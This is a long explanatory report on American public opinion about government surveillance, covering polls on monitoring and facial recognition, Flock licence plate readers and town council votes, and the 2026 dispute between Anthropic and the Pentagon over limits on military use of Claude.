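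The party gap also depends on the target. Monitoring political activists was acceptable to 70% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats, a gap of 51 points, but for gun owners the gap was only 4 points (45% against 41%). Many Republicans may picture left-wing activists, and see gun owners as people like themselves. Blanket approval of monitoring by a Republican government would not explain the difference, since it should produce gaps much closer in size.

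Acceptance of monitoring fell between the two surveys for 11 of the 12 groups that appeared in both, including by 12 points for politicians, 11 for government workers and 9 for suspected terrorists. But the later survey listed 20 groups instead of 12, with additions such as Muslims, people with mental illness and pregnant women. Considering whether the government should monitor pregnant women may make respondents more suspicious of monitoring in general when they answer about the next group. The longer list can't explain the fall in willingness to give up privacy, however, because that question came before it. Some of the decline in support for surveillance is therefore probably real, though its size for any one group is doubtful.

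Whether a person is suspected of a crime affects support for monitoring about as much as who the person is. YouGov listed 13 types of information and asked whether the government may monitor each one always, never, or only when it is investigating the person for a crime. For phone calls, 5% chose always, 61% only during an investigation and 24% never. Answers were similar for most of the other types. The two exceptions, which contextual integrity would predict, were public social media posts, which 17% would always let the government monitor, and medical records, which 45% would never let it monitor.

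The 5% is far below the 56% who, in the poll of June 2013, accepted tracking the phone records of millions of people, most of whom nobody suspected of anything. Opinion may have hardened since, but the questions also differed. The 2013 question was about records of calls, gave terrorism as the purpose and mentioned court orders. The 2026 question gave no purpose and mentioned no court, and respondents could easily have taken it to mean listening in.

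### Limiting facial recognition or banning it

Answers about facial recognition in the 2026 survey seem contradictory. Of those surveyed, 61% accepted government monitoring of people's faces in public, either always (9%) or only when the person is under investigation (52%). Yet 43% supported banning law enforcement agencies from using facial recognition, and 35% opposed a ban.

These results are mostly compatible, because the 61% who accepted the monitoring and the 43% who supported a ban could be largely different people. If all of the 39% who said that such monitoring is never acceptable or that they weren't sure supported a ban, only another 4% of the sample would have to hold both views (61 + 43 − 100). The true overlap is surely larger, because people who are unsure about one question tend to be unsure about the other. Among those aged 30 to 44, 60% accepted the monitoring and 55% supported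 a ban, so at least 15% gave both answers.

These people may hold consistent views, because only the monitoring question specified a criminal investigation. Someone may accept the use of facial recognition to trace a suspect but prefer a ban because they expect the police to use it more widely. A person who wants the government to monitor only suspects' faces could also support retrospective searches but oppose live cameras, which scan everyone. The survey did not offer an answer that made this distinction.

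Only 22% strongly supported a ban, and another 22% weren't sure. Democrats favoured it by 29 points and Republicans opposed it by 22. Among people aged 65 and over, more opposed the ban than supported it, although 49% were very concerned about surveillance of political opponents, the highest share of any age group. Older Americans seem to distinguish more sharply than younger ones between political spying and police work.

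Rules that stop short of a ban were far more popular. Eighty-one percent wanted the government to be open about when and how it uses AI in its decisions, with almost no difference between the parties, and 79% wanted online platforms to tell users when an agency requests their data. Respondents can support disclosure without deciding which uses of AI are acceptable, so these figures are good evidence that people dislike secrecy but weaker evidence of what they would accept once they knew more.

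### Data that the government already holds

People gave the government much of the information that an agency might analyse with AI themselves, when they applied for benefits or filled in a form. During Trump's second term, federal officials have tried to combine more of this information. According to Route Fifty's *Data privacy emerges as a ‘core American value,’ expert says* (2026), they have increasingly demanded that states hand over residents' personal data. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting initiative, also worked on merging federal databases. When news of a planned "master database" broke, Ipsos asked Americans about it and found that two in three thought the government collected too much data about them.

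*Common Concern* (Laird, Dwyer and Anex-Ries, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,008 adults commissioned by CDT, one of the two civil-liberties groups behind the court brief on bulk data. Of those surveyed, 74% were concerned about the privacy and security of the personal data that the government holds. Respondents also thought that misuse of the data could lead to surveillance and deter people from claiming public benefits they are entitled to. They were particularly concerned about data being shared with the police or immigration agencies.

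CDT campaigns for limits on data sharing, so the result supports its position. The headline figure is still credible because it is close to the 71% that Pew, which takes no position on policy, found with a similar question in 2023. The more specific answers have no comparable independent result to check them against. They also depend more on the wording, since asking about "misuse" implies that something has gone wrong.

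Three in four respondents wanted stronger oversight of the government's data practices, according to StateScoop's *Majority of Americans want stronger oversight of government data-sharing*. Some may doubt that the government can protect its files from hackers, while others may fear that it will pass them to the police. Merging databases makes both concerns more reasonable, because it creates a more valuable target for hackers and gives more officials access.

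Concern was high in both parties, although Laird and colleagues found that Democrats worried more about data sharing without consent. People of colour were more concerned about sharing with police and immigration agencies, as the privacy calculus predicts if they expect more harm from those agencies. Older Americans were consistently more worried about the collection and storage of their data.

The answers about benefits hint that concern about data might stop some eligible people from claiming. Even if only a small fraction stopped, the harm would fall on people who need help and have broken no law. But respondents who expect misuse to put people off have not necessarily given up a benefit themselves, and many would never have to choose between protecting their privacy and paying their rent.

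### Chilling effects

In June 2026, 25% of Americans told YouGov that they had at some point chosen not to post something online or send a message because they were concerned that the US government might monitor it, compared with 24% a year earlier. Many more, 46%, thought that surveillance makes people in general less likely to express political views online.

The 25% is a weak measure of how many people have censored themselves. The question was whether they had ever held back, so a person's true answer can't change from yes to no. Yet the share of Democrats who answered yes fell from 33% to 28% between the surveys, while the share of Republicans rose from 16% to 21%. Both changes could be chance, which suggests that the parties' apparent convergence is noise. People also forget messages they never sent, and those most wary of surveillance may be reluctant to tell a polling company that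 they held back. The wording also doesn't distinguish between someone who dropped a criticism of the president and someone who decided against a joke about bombs.

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, avoided the problem of self-reports by studying web traffic. In *Chilling Effects*, published in 2016, he examined 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. He chose them using a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security had compiled for monitoring social media. He used a method called an interrupted time series, fitting a trend to monthly page views before Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 and testing whether the level or slope changed when they happened. Views had been rising before the disclosures, but then dropped by nearly 30% and began to trend downward.

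Reading an encyclopedia is lawful, so a drop in readership after the disclosures is the kind of effect that critics of surveillance fear. Penney also used page counts instead of a poll, so readers had no reason to shape their answers to impress a pollster. But the study was not an experiment in which only some readers were told about the NSA. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, in which case some of the drop was a return to normal. Page counts also can't show who stopped reading, or why. English Wikipedia has readers all over the world, so the result doesn't measure American behaviour specifically.

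An experiment can test for cause. *Under Surveillance*, also published in 2016, reports one that the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff ran with 255 participants. She reminded some of them, chosen at random, that the government monitors people online, and showed everyone a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State. She then asked how willing they were to respond to the post, what they thought of the strikes, and what they believed most other Americans thought.

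People tend to keep quiet when they think they are in the minority, a pattern communication researchers call the spiral of silence. Stoycheff found that the reminder strengthened this tendency, mainly among participants who considered surveillance justified. If she is right, polls on whether monitoring is acceptable could miss much of the harm, because people who approve of it would be the most likely to silence themselves when they disagree with the majority. The evidence is thin, though, because the finding depends on a combination of the reminder, the participant's view of surveillance and their sense of public opinion, and 255 people is a small sample for separating the three. Stoycheff also measured willingness to respond to an invented post, which may be a poor guide to what people write to their friends.

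## Licence plate readers and police cameras in American towns

Licence plate readers stand on poles beside the road, where Americans can see them, unlike the NSA's collection of their phone records, but few people paid them much attention before 2025. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, now supplies about four in five of the readers in the country. In April 2026, Tom Tiffany, a Republican running for governor of Wisconsin, said he didn't know what Flock cameras were. *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* (Rankin, 2026) reports that by September he was promising to pause state funding for them, and both candidates for governor of Pennsylvania wanted them banned.

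### How the network works

A plate reader photographs each passing vehicle, and software turns the plate in the image into text. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026) describes how the system can check this text against a "hot list" of vehicles that interest the police and alert an officer to a match, and how it stores each reading, along with the vehicle's type and colour, for later searches.

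Flock says it has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opened an investigation into the company in August 2026, said the cameras scan more than 20 billion vehicles a month. That is about 5,500 per camera per day, and nobody suspects the great majority of those drivers of anything.

Flock used to recommend that police keep the readings for 30 days. In August 2026 it cut the recommendation to seven days, though existing customers can keep their old settings, according to Watford (2026), a reporter for the news service Stateline. Detectives can also keep readings for longer as evidence in an active case. The ACLU wants a 48-hour limit, and warned that much more data could be kept beyond seven days if a search is enough to preserve it. Even a week of readings can show where someone works and sleeps, if there are cameras on the right roads.

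Retention periods limit how far back a search can go, and sharing settings determine who can run one. A police department can share its camera data with particular agencies, with agencies across its state or with agencies nationwide. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, describes how immigration agencies reached local data in Washington State. At least eight police and sheriff's departments opened a "front door" by sharing their networks directly with the US Border Patrol in 2025. At least ten more had a "back door", meaning that Border Patrol apparently had access the department had never explicitly agreed to. Local officers also ran searches for federal agencies, which is known as "side door" access.

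Some police chiefs were as surprised as residents to learn who had access to their camera data. Police in Renton, a suburb of Seattle, told the national broadcaster NPR, in a report carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), that they had never ticked a box to give federal agencies access. They and other departments said it had been unclear who had access through a setting called "national lookup".

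### Immigration searches, stalking and a lost dog

The controversy began in May 2025 with 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*. Researchers had used a public records request to get Flock search logs from Danville, Illinois, which include the reason officers must enter for each search. The logs contained more than 4,000 searches that state and local police had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. Officers around the country had entered reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE". Some of the searches that mentioned ICE dated from the Biden administration, but all those that gave "immigration" as the reason came after Trump's inauguration.

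ICE had no contract with Flock, so it relied on local officers. Customs and Border Protection, which includes the Border Patrol, had its own access and regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. Flock responded in August 2025 by pausing its pilot programs with federal agencies.

This was function creep on a national scale. Flock had marketed the system to small towns as a way to catch car thieves and find missing people. Immigration agents later began to benefit from the cameras, which still recorded the same kinds of information. The theory of contextual integrity predicts that people will object to this kind of change in use.

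People were also angry that some police officers used the cameras for private ends. Watford cites a Washington Post investigation from August 2026, which found that nearly 50 officers had been accused of unauthorised searches or charged over them, many for tracking partners, former partners or relatives. Savannah, Georgia, fired four officers and two civilian employees that month. ABC News' *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse* (2026) reports that authorities in Kentucky alleged an officer had used Flock to track his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times.

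Fifty officers is a small number for a system that thousands of agencies use, although nobody knows how many others went undetected. Savannah found its cases with Flock's own audit software, and the immigration searches came to light through Flock's logs. These safeguards were meant to reassure people, but they also supplied much of the evidence against the system. An agency that kept no such records might have faced fewer scandals even if it behaved worse.

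Mistakes in the hot list added to the fear. In August 2026, police in Wisconsin stopped Amber Newell at gunpoint after a camera flagged her car as connected with a homicide. Milwaukee police said an employee had failed to remove an outdated alert. Flock claims fewer than nine human-reported errors per million alerts, but that figure leaves out errors nobody reports. It may also leave out cases like Newell's, in which the list was at fault rather than the camera.

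The episode that reached the most people involved doorbell cameras rather than plate readers. Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, had planned to connect Flock's system to Community Requests, a feature that lets Ring customers volunteer footage to the police. In February 2026, Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party, which uses AI to look for lost pets through its customers' cameras. Many viewers thought the tool could search for people just as easily. Ring dropped the Flock partnership days later, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026).

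Ring told Fortune (2026) that the connection had never gone live and that no videos had been shared. It attributed the cancellation to the time and resources the work would have needed, and didn't mention the public reaction. Flock's reputation still suffered because of an advertisement about another company's product. People were reacting to what linked cameras could do, and the privacy calculus can explain that reaction only if people count harms that have not happened yet.

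### What the towns decided

By late August 2026, more than 90 cities had moved to cancel or reject Flock contracts, according to DeFlock, a group that campaigns against the cameras. That is equivalent to about 1.5% of the 6,000 communities where Flock says it operates. The councils that acted objected to different things.

In Mountain View, California, the main complaint was about data sharing. Police there discovered early in 2026 that a "nationwide" setting had given federal agencies access to the city's data, in breach of state law and the department's own policy. A statewide setting had also been on for 29 of the 30 cameras since they were installed. The City of Berkeley (2026) says that Flock had silently switched on both settings, and that more than 250 Californian agencies had used the statewide one to run about 600,000 unauthorised searches. The police chief shut down the cameras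 on February 2, saying he had lost confidence in the company, and the council voted unanimously on February 24 to end the contract.

The federal agencies that Berkeley lists as examples are the firearms bureau ATF, the Air Force and the inspector general of the government's property agency, none of which is an immigration agency. But the mayor, Emily Ann Ramos, was referring to immigration enforcement when she told the council how "terrifying" the situation was for the community (San José Spotlight, 2026). Once residents knew that the city didn't control who searched its data, they could reasonably imagine immigration agencies, which they feared most, getting it.

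Two Arizona municipalities ended their contracts within three hours of each other on August 26. Tempe, which leans Democratic, had audited its searches every month and found no misuse. Earlier in August, it had also stopped sharing data automatically with other agencies. The mayor, Corey Woods, said the cameras had helped the police but that "the risk of misuse is too great", and the city said it wouldn't look for another supplier. Cave Creek, a small town that leans Republican, objected mainly to the data-sharing network. Its officials concluded that they couldn't guarantee residents' privacy once outside agencies had the data, according to Gioino (2026), in *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*.

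Flock replied that cases would take longer to solve without the cameras and that some missing children might not get home. By the company's own count, its technology helped to solve about a million crimes and find about 10,000 missing people in a year, but "helped" can cover anything from the decisive clue to a routine check. The figures also don't show how many of the crimes police would have solved without the cameras, which a council would need to know to weigh the benefit. But many police chiefs share the company's view. Mitchell Davis, who heads the police in Hazel Crest, Illinois, and a national organisation of Black police executives, told Rankin that the technology was "invaluable" and that towns should punish misuse instead of removing the cameras.

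Oklahoma City's council renewed its Flock camera contract in August despite widespread opposition from residents, but imposed new oversight on Flock for the first time (Smothers, 2026, *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*). The 5–3 vote came after police had disclosed two cases of misuse by officers (Frank, 2026, *Oklahoma City renews Flock surveillance camera contract despite privacy concerns*). Carrollton, Texas, renewed its contract for 82 cameras on September 15, also over residents' objections.

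Other towns had already tried limits and found them insufficient. In Flagstaff, Arizona, for example, the police cut the time they kept data from 30 days to 14, allowed only local agencies to have access and banned immigration searches. The council still voted unanimously on December 16, 2025, to stop using the cameras because public concern persisted, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Flagstaff deactivates all 32 Flock Safety cameras following council vote* (2025).

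Two later votes on other suppliers' cameras help to separate dislike of Flock from dislike of plate readers. *Flock is out in Reno* (Heath, 2026) reports that on October 21, 2026, Reno, Nevada, replaced its Flock cameras with plate readers from Axon under an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that the council in Albany, California, turned down a smaller Motorola system it was offered in September, and that immigration was again a prominent concern.

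All these votes are poor evidence of what most residents think. For example, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety* (Matos, 2026) reports that dozens of people urged the council in Columbia, Missouri, to leave Flock before it voted 5–2 on November 9 not to renew. People who attend public hearings usually feel strongly, and a councillor may worry more about them than about a silent majority that likes the cameras.

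### Opinion before the controversy

Two American studies from before 2025 asked about similar technologies when most people had heard little about them. *Public Perceptions of U.S. Government Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (Boudreaux, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,841 members of a nationally representative panel about facial recognition, plate readers, phone location data and software that scores people for risk. The Department of Homeland Security sponsored the survey, and the researchers designed the questions in 2020.

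Answers were similar for all four technologies but varied greatly with the purpose. For facial recognition, 82% supported using it to identify a child victim of a crime and 79% to identify a suspect. Support fell to 42% (with 30% opposed) for finding someone suspected of violating immigration law, and to 33% for identifying people at protests. About 40% of the answers on whether the benefits outweighed the risks were neutral or ambiguous. Many people evidently had no firm view and could form one in response to later news.

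The other study, by Brewer and colleagues (2022), looked at where such views might come from. It linked watching crime programmes and Fox News to support for police use of facial recognition. This correlation can't establish that television persuades people to accept surveillance, because people choose what they watch, and those who already admire the police may prefer crime programmes.

Some other trait could also cause both the viewing and the support. Conrey and Haney examine two plausible ones, authoritarianism and fear of crime, in *Understanding Attitudes Toward Police Surveillance*. Age is another, since older Americans watch more television news and are more favourable to plate readers. Researchers can adjust statistically only for the traits they measured. A better test would assign people at random to watch different programmes and then compare their views, although a few hours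 of viewing may not have the same effect as years of viewing at home.

### Polls in 2026

The polls from 2026 disagree about whether Americans support plate readers.

| Survey | Respondents | Support | Oppose | Neutral, unsure or no answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CivicScience | Not published | 43% | 36% | 21% |
| YouGov | 20,000 | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| National Policing Institute | 1,435 | 35% | 54% | 11% |

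CivicScience, a polling company that sells consumer data to advertisers, published its figures without a sample size, dates or method, so they deserve the least weight. According to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*, YouGov shared its results with The Washington Post, and they reversed those of a year earlier, when a majority favoured the cameras. The third survey, *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, is by the National Policing Institute, a policing research organisation, and has the most detailed questions. It used an opt-in sample, so its exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between answers to its questions.

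CivicScience also asked about safeguards. Among respondents with an opinion, 52% supported requiring a case number for every search, 43% supported cutting retention from 30 days to seven, and 41% supported blocking federal agencies. Cancelling contracts over privacy also had 43% support. Support was lower among all respondents, including those who were unsure. If a fifth were unsure, for example, about 34% of all respondents supported cancelling contracts.

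The National Policing Institute's result is close to that, with one-third of respondents wanting existing programs to end. Police1's *Survey* reported that another 45% would keep them with new restrictions and 16% would keep them unchanged. Since 54% opposed the use of plate readers in their community, at least one respondent in seven opposed the cameras but would keep them. These respondents may think it wasteful to scrap a system the town has already paid for, or they may object to the way police use it now.

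Purpose mattered most, as Boudreaux and colleagues had also found. Eighty-eight percent of respondents accepted using plate readers to find missing or abducted children, and more than 80% accepted using them to investigate violent crime or recover stolen vehicles, but only 18% accepted using them to monitor protests. The controversy does not seem to have much reduced support for the original purposes. KSL's *Americans support targeted AI surveillance, oppose 'indiscriminate' monitoring* describes a similar distinction even in a Harris Poll survey for LiveView Technologies, a surveillance company with a commercial interest in public support for targeted surveillance.

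In the institute's survey, 58% said they would be more supportive if their police adopted the safeguards they had picked, the most popular of which was an independent external audit. That figure probably overstates what safeguards can achieve, because people are poor at predicting their own opinions and real restrictions in Flagstaff did not end the dispute.

The institute also showed respondents accurate but one-sided arguments, which moved their policy preferences by only 4.4 points in one direction and 3.0 in the other. Shifts that small could be due to chance in a sample of this size. The institute concludes that messaging doesn't change views, but a short argument in a questionnaire is a weak test of how a year of news about stalking and deportation can affect them.

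Some people have also changed their behaviour. About 12% said that worry about the cameras had led them to change a route or reconsider a trip in the past year. If accurate, this is a chilling effect, but the figure relies on memory and may include people who took another street once. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Brady O'Rourke blocks a camera's view in Crystal, Minnesota, several times a week with a sign taped to a roof rake. Others have sawn cameras down or shot at them.

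### Cameras, sharing or the receiving agency

The agency receiving the data explains why the issue arose when it did better than the cameras alone, which had stood beside roads for years without much protest. The first national story was about ICE, and residents in several towns said they objected because they feared immigration agents.

Coralville, Iowa, comes closest to isolating the effect of who receives the data. The city had two Flock cameras and a rule against sharing their data with immigration agencies. Little Village reported that the state attorney general's office warned the council to drop the rule or risk losing all state funding, and that the council then voted 3–1 to cancel the contract. The warning changed who was likely to receive the data, but not the cameras or the company. Opposition had been growing for months, though, so the council might eventually have cancelled anyway.

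The widest political gap in the National Policing Institute's survey was over concern that ICE could get the data, with almost 72 points between very liberal and conservative respondents. Fear of ICE therefore does not explain the opposition in Republican towns. Stalking by police officers can worry people whatever they think about immigration, which may be why Hawley and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, attacked the company on the same day.

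Data sharing connects these complaints. If only the local police could search a town's cameras, residents would mainly have to decide whether they trusted those officers. A national network requires them to trust thousands of agencies and the company that manages the settings. According to Northeaster, Connie Buesgens, a councillor in Columbia Heights, Minnesota, called the cameras a "great tool" but was disappointed about trust in Flock, and her council voted unanimously to drop the cameras.

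Most likely, immigration searches made people notice the sharing, which then made some of them reconsider the cameras. YouGov's reversal fits this account, although its 2025 survey may have come before most people had heard about the searches. This account would also explain why restrictions failed in Flagstaff and Tempe. By the time those cities closed their networks to outsiders, many residents were asking whether the police should be recording everyone's movements at all.

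## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic set limits on how the US Department of War could use its AI, including one on surveillance of Americans, and the department refused to accept them. The dispute led pollsters to ask whether a private company should be able to stop the government from using its AI, which they had rarely asked before.

### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, which are mostly undisputed. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign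 intelligence, for example. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. Both bans were written into the contract, but Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing them.

In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

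Two days later, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)". *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* (Ford, 2026) reports that Amodei refused the demand the same day. He called Hegseth's threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

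On February 27, shortly before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and he formally designated it a supply chain risk on March 3. Negotiations continued, and on March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary handling them, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The two sides did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. By then its rival OpenAI had made an agreement with the Pentagon.

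### What each side argued

The government mainly argued that elected officials, not companies, should make military decisions. Parnell said the department would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, and Hegseth said that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". By this reasoning, voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but have no such power over Dario Amodei. Congress and the courts already decide what is lawful, so a supplier has no authority to add its own rules.

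The department also worried about reliability, because an army that builds its plans around a product needs to know that the product will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the ban that he had no objection to that use.

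Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argues that a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it "reserves control over lawful military uses".

Anthropic accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that Claude was unsuitable for two jobs. It didn't think Claude could reliably choose whom to kill. On surveillance, Amodei told Michael that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

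If mass surveillance is illegal and the Pentagon has no interest in it, the Pentagon should have lost nothing by promising not to carry it out. The deadlock most likely arose because the two sides defined mass surveillance differently. "All lawful uses" would permit anything Congress has not yet prohibited. The government treats the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases of phone location data as lawful, for example, but many people would call it mass surveillance if AI searched such data for millions of phones.

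EFF (2026), a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in court, bases its argument on this gap in the law. It would rather Congress protected Americans' privacy than rely on Big Tech to do so, which it describes as "something no one wants, including Big Tech". But it says that while Congress does nothing, companies must be free to set limits without being punished. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also called for legislation.

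The objection about elected government is serious, and Anthropic's offer to leave answers only part of it. A company that declines a job doesn't govern anyone, since the government can hire another company, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. But this answer gets weaker as the number of capable suppliers falls, because if only one company had a model good enough for the work, its terms of service would come close to being public policy.

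### Two courts, two answers

The courts have had to decide how far the government could go in punishing a refusal. Nobody argued that the government must buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. The law Hegseth had cited in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could access Claude once the department was running it, and noted that the government had backed away from that claim. She concluded that the measures came from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, and that they violated the company's right to free speech. She also noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a fear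 of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to a second designation, made under a broader 2018 law. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on April 8 the court refused to suspend that designation, citing the active military conflict, and on September 25 upheld it. The 2–1 majority held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no remote switch, but the department would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic would shape how each one behaved. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down during military operations.

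Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed three panels that sided with the executive since 2018.

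### Four polls in three weeks

Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports a survey conducted on February 25 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. Amodei refused the next day, so respondents were judging threats rather than an actual ban.

Three more polls followed in March. Data for Progress (2026) surveyed likely voters for Demand Progress. The polling company Change Research published *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) without naming an outside sponsor. Rocco (2026), in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, announced a second Morning Consult survey, this one for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

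| Poll | Date and respondents | Sponsor | What the pollster asked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morning Consult | February 25; 1,976 adults | ITIF | Should AI companies be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance, or be required to give the military full access? | 53% allow, 29% require |
| Data for Progress | March 6–8; 1,251 likely voters | Demand Progress | Should the government "be able to compel" unrestricted access to AI for analysing citizens' personal data? | 29% yes, 66% no |
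| Rocco | March 6–8; 2,200 adults | ARI | Are you concerned that AI tools could enable "unprecedented government surveillance" of citizens? | 76% concerned |
| Change Research | March 8–12; 1,541 registered voters | None named | Do you side with Anthropic, or with Hegseth and the Department of War? | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth |

In all four polls, more respondents supported the limits Anthropic wanted, or at least shared the worry behind them, than disagreed. The margins ranged from comfortable to overwhelming, mostly because the questions differed.

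Opposition varied with the proposed use of the AI, even within one survey. Data for Progress also asked about compelling access for military operations, after mentioning competition with China and Russia and companies' objections to weapons that kill without human approval. On this question, 53% were opposed and 39% in favour, compared with 66% and 29% on the question about citizens' data. The same people answered both questions, so the 13-point difference in opposition isn't due to a difference in samples. It may be partly due to the mention of foreign rivals, which appeared only in the military question.

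The four polls' published wording never includes the word "lawful", which probably helped Anthropic's side. The Pentagon had demanded access for all lawful uses, and its defenders considered that word essential. Data for Progress asked about "unrestricted" access and Morning Consult about "full" access, which could suggest permission to break the law. Hegseth had used "unrestricted" himself, but only alongside "for every LAWFUL purpose".

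The answers a poll offers also affect its results. Morning Consult found that 54% called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous and a violation of privacy and civil liberties, while 30% called it necessary for safety. In the same survey, however, 46% said the government should be able to use AI surveillance, but only on specific targets and with a warrant. Change Research first asked, without naming anyone, what should happen if a company doesn't want the military to use its software for certain purposes. In response, 42% said the company should decide, 17% said the military should be able to use the technology regardless, and 23% wanted the two to work out a compromise.

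When Change Research then described the actual dispute and removed the compromise option, support for the company's side rose by 5 points and support for the military's by 14. Many people who prefer a compromise seem to lean toward the military when they have to choose. The second question described Anthropic's rules as a way "to prevent misuse", which favours the company, but it also presented them as limits on the military and did not mention surveillance of Americans.

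Two of the three sponsors campaign for limits like the ones their polls found popular, and ARI's president, Brad Carson, had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the supply-chain designation. ARI's 76% presumably includes people who were only somewhat concerned. In Morning Consult's survey for ITIF, 53% were *very* concerned about mass surveillance of Americans, which is compatible with ARI's figure but a much less striking headline. The share was at least as high for the other five items on the list, which included misinformation and other countries' military AI, but never above 56%. As in other surveys that ask people to rate a list of AI harms, prompting seems to have produced general alarm more than a ranking.

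Demand Progress said in a press release that voters "strongly oppose" the administration's plans to use AI for spying and war. Its pollster did not ask about any such plans, and the Pentagon denied having plans for domestic spying. Fewer than half of voters strongly opposed compelled access, with 43% strongly opposed for citizens' data and 32% for military operations.

In February, 56% of respondents had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and only 12% had heard "a lot". Some 30% were also unsure what to think of supply-chain-risk designations, the penalty at issue. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 50% of those aware of the dispute saw penalising Anthropic as government overreach, while 35% saw it as necessary for national security. A separate summary gives figures of 47% and 29%, apparently for all adults.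 Hearing about the dispute therefore seems mostly to have given unsure people an opinion, without helping either side much.

No pollster reported how many people wanted the Pentagon to simply buy its AI from another company and leave Anthropic alone. Amodei had offered that outcome, and Judge Lin confirmed that the department was free to choose it. Many people who dislike both government compulsion and corporate vetoes would probably have supported it.

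### Where Republicans divide

A majority of Democrats sided with the company on every question, while Republicans sided with it on some and against it on others. The table shows the share who sided with AI companies or opposed forcing them.

| Position | All | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies have a responsibility to set limits, even if the government disagrees (Morning Consult) | 67% | 73% | 65% | 8 |
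| Companies should be allowed to restrict uses (Morning Consult) | 53% | 58% | 43% | 15 |
| Government should not be able to compel access for analysing citizens' data (Data for Progress) | 66% | 74% | 52% | 22 |
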